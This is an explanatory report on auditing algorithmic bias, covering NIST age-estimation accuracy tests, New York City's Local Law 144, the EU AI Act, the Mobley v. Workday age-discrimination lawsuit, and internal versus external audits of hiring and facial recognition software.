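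Age estimates made from a face can also be checked against a right answer, because the tester knows each person's date of birth. NIST reports the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimates are too high or too low. Biometric Update reported that in 2024 the most accurate algorithm was off by an average of 2.4 years on police mugshots and 2.8 years on application photographs. It also ranked first when NIST compared men and women born in six regions of the world.

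If software overestimates every teenager's age by three years and underestimates every pensioner's by three years, its average error is the same for both groups, but only the errors on teenagers could let minors buy alcohol. NIST therefore also runs a test called Challenge 25, named after the British shop policy of asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. A false positive is a minor whom the software estimates to be 25 or over. The lowest false positive rate was 2.4 per cent in 2024 and 1.7 per cent in May 2026. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that disparities between demographic groups are shrinking in the newest algorithms.

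### What the law asks of employers

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish selection-rate ratios calculated by an independent auditor. The ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so an employer could comply with the law even if its software rejected every applicant over 50, although federal and state law would still forbid that.

The law is also weak in practice. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that each violation can cost up to $1,500 a day, but that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found fault with the enforcement. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to their tools, and some conclude that it doesn't. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city also allows a vendor to give its auditor data from several employers, and that the official worked example appears to merge all the data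 into one calculation. If pymetrics had been audited that way, it could have published ratios of 0.90 and 0.91 without mentioning any position with adverse impact.

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers of this software have to manage the risks, check their data for bias and make human oversight possible. They generally assess their own compliance, with no outside auditor. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer apply.

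American federal law has no audit requirement of this kind, but applicants can sue without proving intent if a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group, which is known as disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact theory in civil rights cases. That leaves much of the enforcement to private lawsuits.

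### The Workday case

In the most closely watched of these lawsuits, filed in February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its tools. Some rejections arrived within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The plaintiffs argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, could have revealed his race. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the claim of disparate impact.

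In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday then argued, as two federal appeals courts had concluded, that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Judge Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026, as HR Dive (2026) reported, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

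The March ruling lets older applicants' claims proceed, but it isn't a finding that Workday's software disadvantages them. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a court deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes the plaintiffs' account is true. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that in June Lin dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim without testing it, because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

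In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims and to refuse a class action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers switch on and configure the AI features, and that there is no evidence the software ever scored most of the 15,000 people. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over contain no ages. Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

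The missing ages are a serious obstacle to any audit. The people who joined the lawsuit can supply their ages, but an auditor also needs the ages of all other applicants, including those who got interviews, to calculate selection rates. The auditor could estimate ages, with some error, for applicants who gave a graduation year.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence, because people joined the lawsuit after being turned down and would describe rejections either way. A better test would compare how often employers advanced applicants over and under 40, before and after they switched a feature on. If the gap between the two age groups widened only at employers that switched it on, the software would be a plausible cause.

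Workday told HR Dive that it does not train its tools to use or identify race, age or disability. That may be true, but a tool can still select groups at different rates without that information. The pymetrics models also received no information about race.

### Audits from inside and outside

A vendor is in the best position to audit its own product because it has every application and every version of the model. It can rerun old cases, test changes before release, and fix the problems it finds. At the request of Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, which no outsider could have done without the company's help. Each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of the models.

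But a vendor also chooses what to measure and what to publish. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported that the company's recommendations showed no difference large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Their pooled figures were right, and Bommasani and colleagues got similar ones. The outside team reached a different conclusion because it analyzed each position separately, which the vendor had no commercial reason to do.

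NIST tests every developer's algorithm on the same secret photographs, so the results are comparable and nobody can train on the test. However, NIST does not certify products, and its results apply only to the versions that developers submit. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that British police were using Cognitec software from 2020, although the company had since updated it several times. A good result for the latest version would not have shown how well the police's version worked.

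The National Physical Laboratory could test the right version because the Home Office commissioned the work. That kind of access may let the customer control when others learn the results. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard about the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

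Bommasani and colleagues negotiated a better agreement with pymetrics, one that protected confidential business information but gave the company no power to edit or block the findings. Few vendors are likely to offer the same now, and the researchers worry that their results will discourage others from sharing data or even recording applicants' race. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a legal right of access, like the one European law gives those who study the largest online platforms.
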